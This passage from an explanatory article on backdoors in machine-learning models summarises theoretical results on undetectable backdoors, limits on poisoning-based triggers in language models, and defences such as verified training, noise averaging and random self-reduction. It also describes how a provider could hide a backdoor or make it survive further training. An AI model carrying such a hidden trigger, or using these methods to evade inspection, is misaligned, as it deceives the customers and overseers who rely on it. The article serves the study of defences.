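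In the last two, the trigger is the same small change for every input, so anyone who compares one altered application with its original learns how to alter all the others. The signature method doesn't have this weakness.

These results rule out a general inspection service that certifies any finished model as free of backdoors. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has hidden one this well in a large language model. The first layer of both simple networks keeps its random numbers, whereas developers of language models train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

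The difference between supplying data and controlling the training also appears in the theory. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can act only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the trigger rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attackers and defenders both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both failed when it was cryptographically hard.

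This theorem helps a developer who worries about outsiders more than a customer who worries about the developer. But the defender needs a representative set of examples labeled as triggers or non-triggers, and an owner who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such set. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the rule. It doesn't guarantee that the defender will notice the backdoor or be able to remove it, and it doesn't cover an attacker who also designs the training inputs around a secret key.

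### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who can't detect a backdoor might still prevent it or make it useless. For example, the customer can ask the provider to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. Since tampering with the random numbers used in training is enough to plant a backdoor, the customer also has to supply those numbers or check how the provider generated them. Such proofs currently take far more work than the training, and they don't help a customer who relies on the provider to choose the procedure.

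Further training is a less promising way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can convert any network into one of similar size that ordinary training steps don't change. A customer would notice that the model had stopped learning, but the backdoor would remain.

Adding random noise works better. Instead of evaluating one loan application, the bank evaluates many copies with slightly different numbers and averages the results. If the trigger is a change of a few dollars and the copies vary by hundreds, the original and the altered application get nearly the same average. The bank can do this without knowing whether a backdoor exists, but it needs to know roughly how large the trigger could be, because a provider who knows the amount of noise can design a larger trigger. More noise also makes the decisions less accurate. The method works best when similar inputs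 deserve similar answers, which is reasonable for loan amounts but not for emails, where adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

Later work, such as *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), which Kaneko cites, also looks for ways to remove backdoors without detecting them. An older idea from computer science shows how this can be possible. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs, in arithmetic where large numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. To evaluate a suspicious input x, the customer picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

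f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Each question looks random on its own, so the attacker's chosen x never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the customer gets a wrong answer at most 2% of the time, and can repeat the method with new random numbers and take the most common result. The method works because the customer knows what kind of rule the correct answers follow, but nobody knows such a rule for deciding whether a colleague has really changed address.
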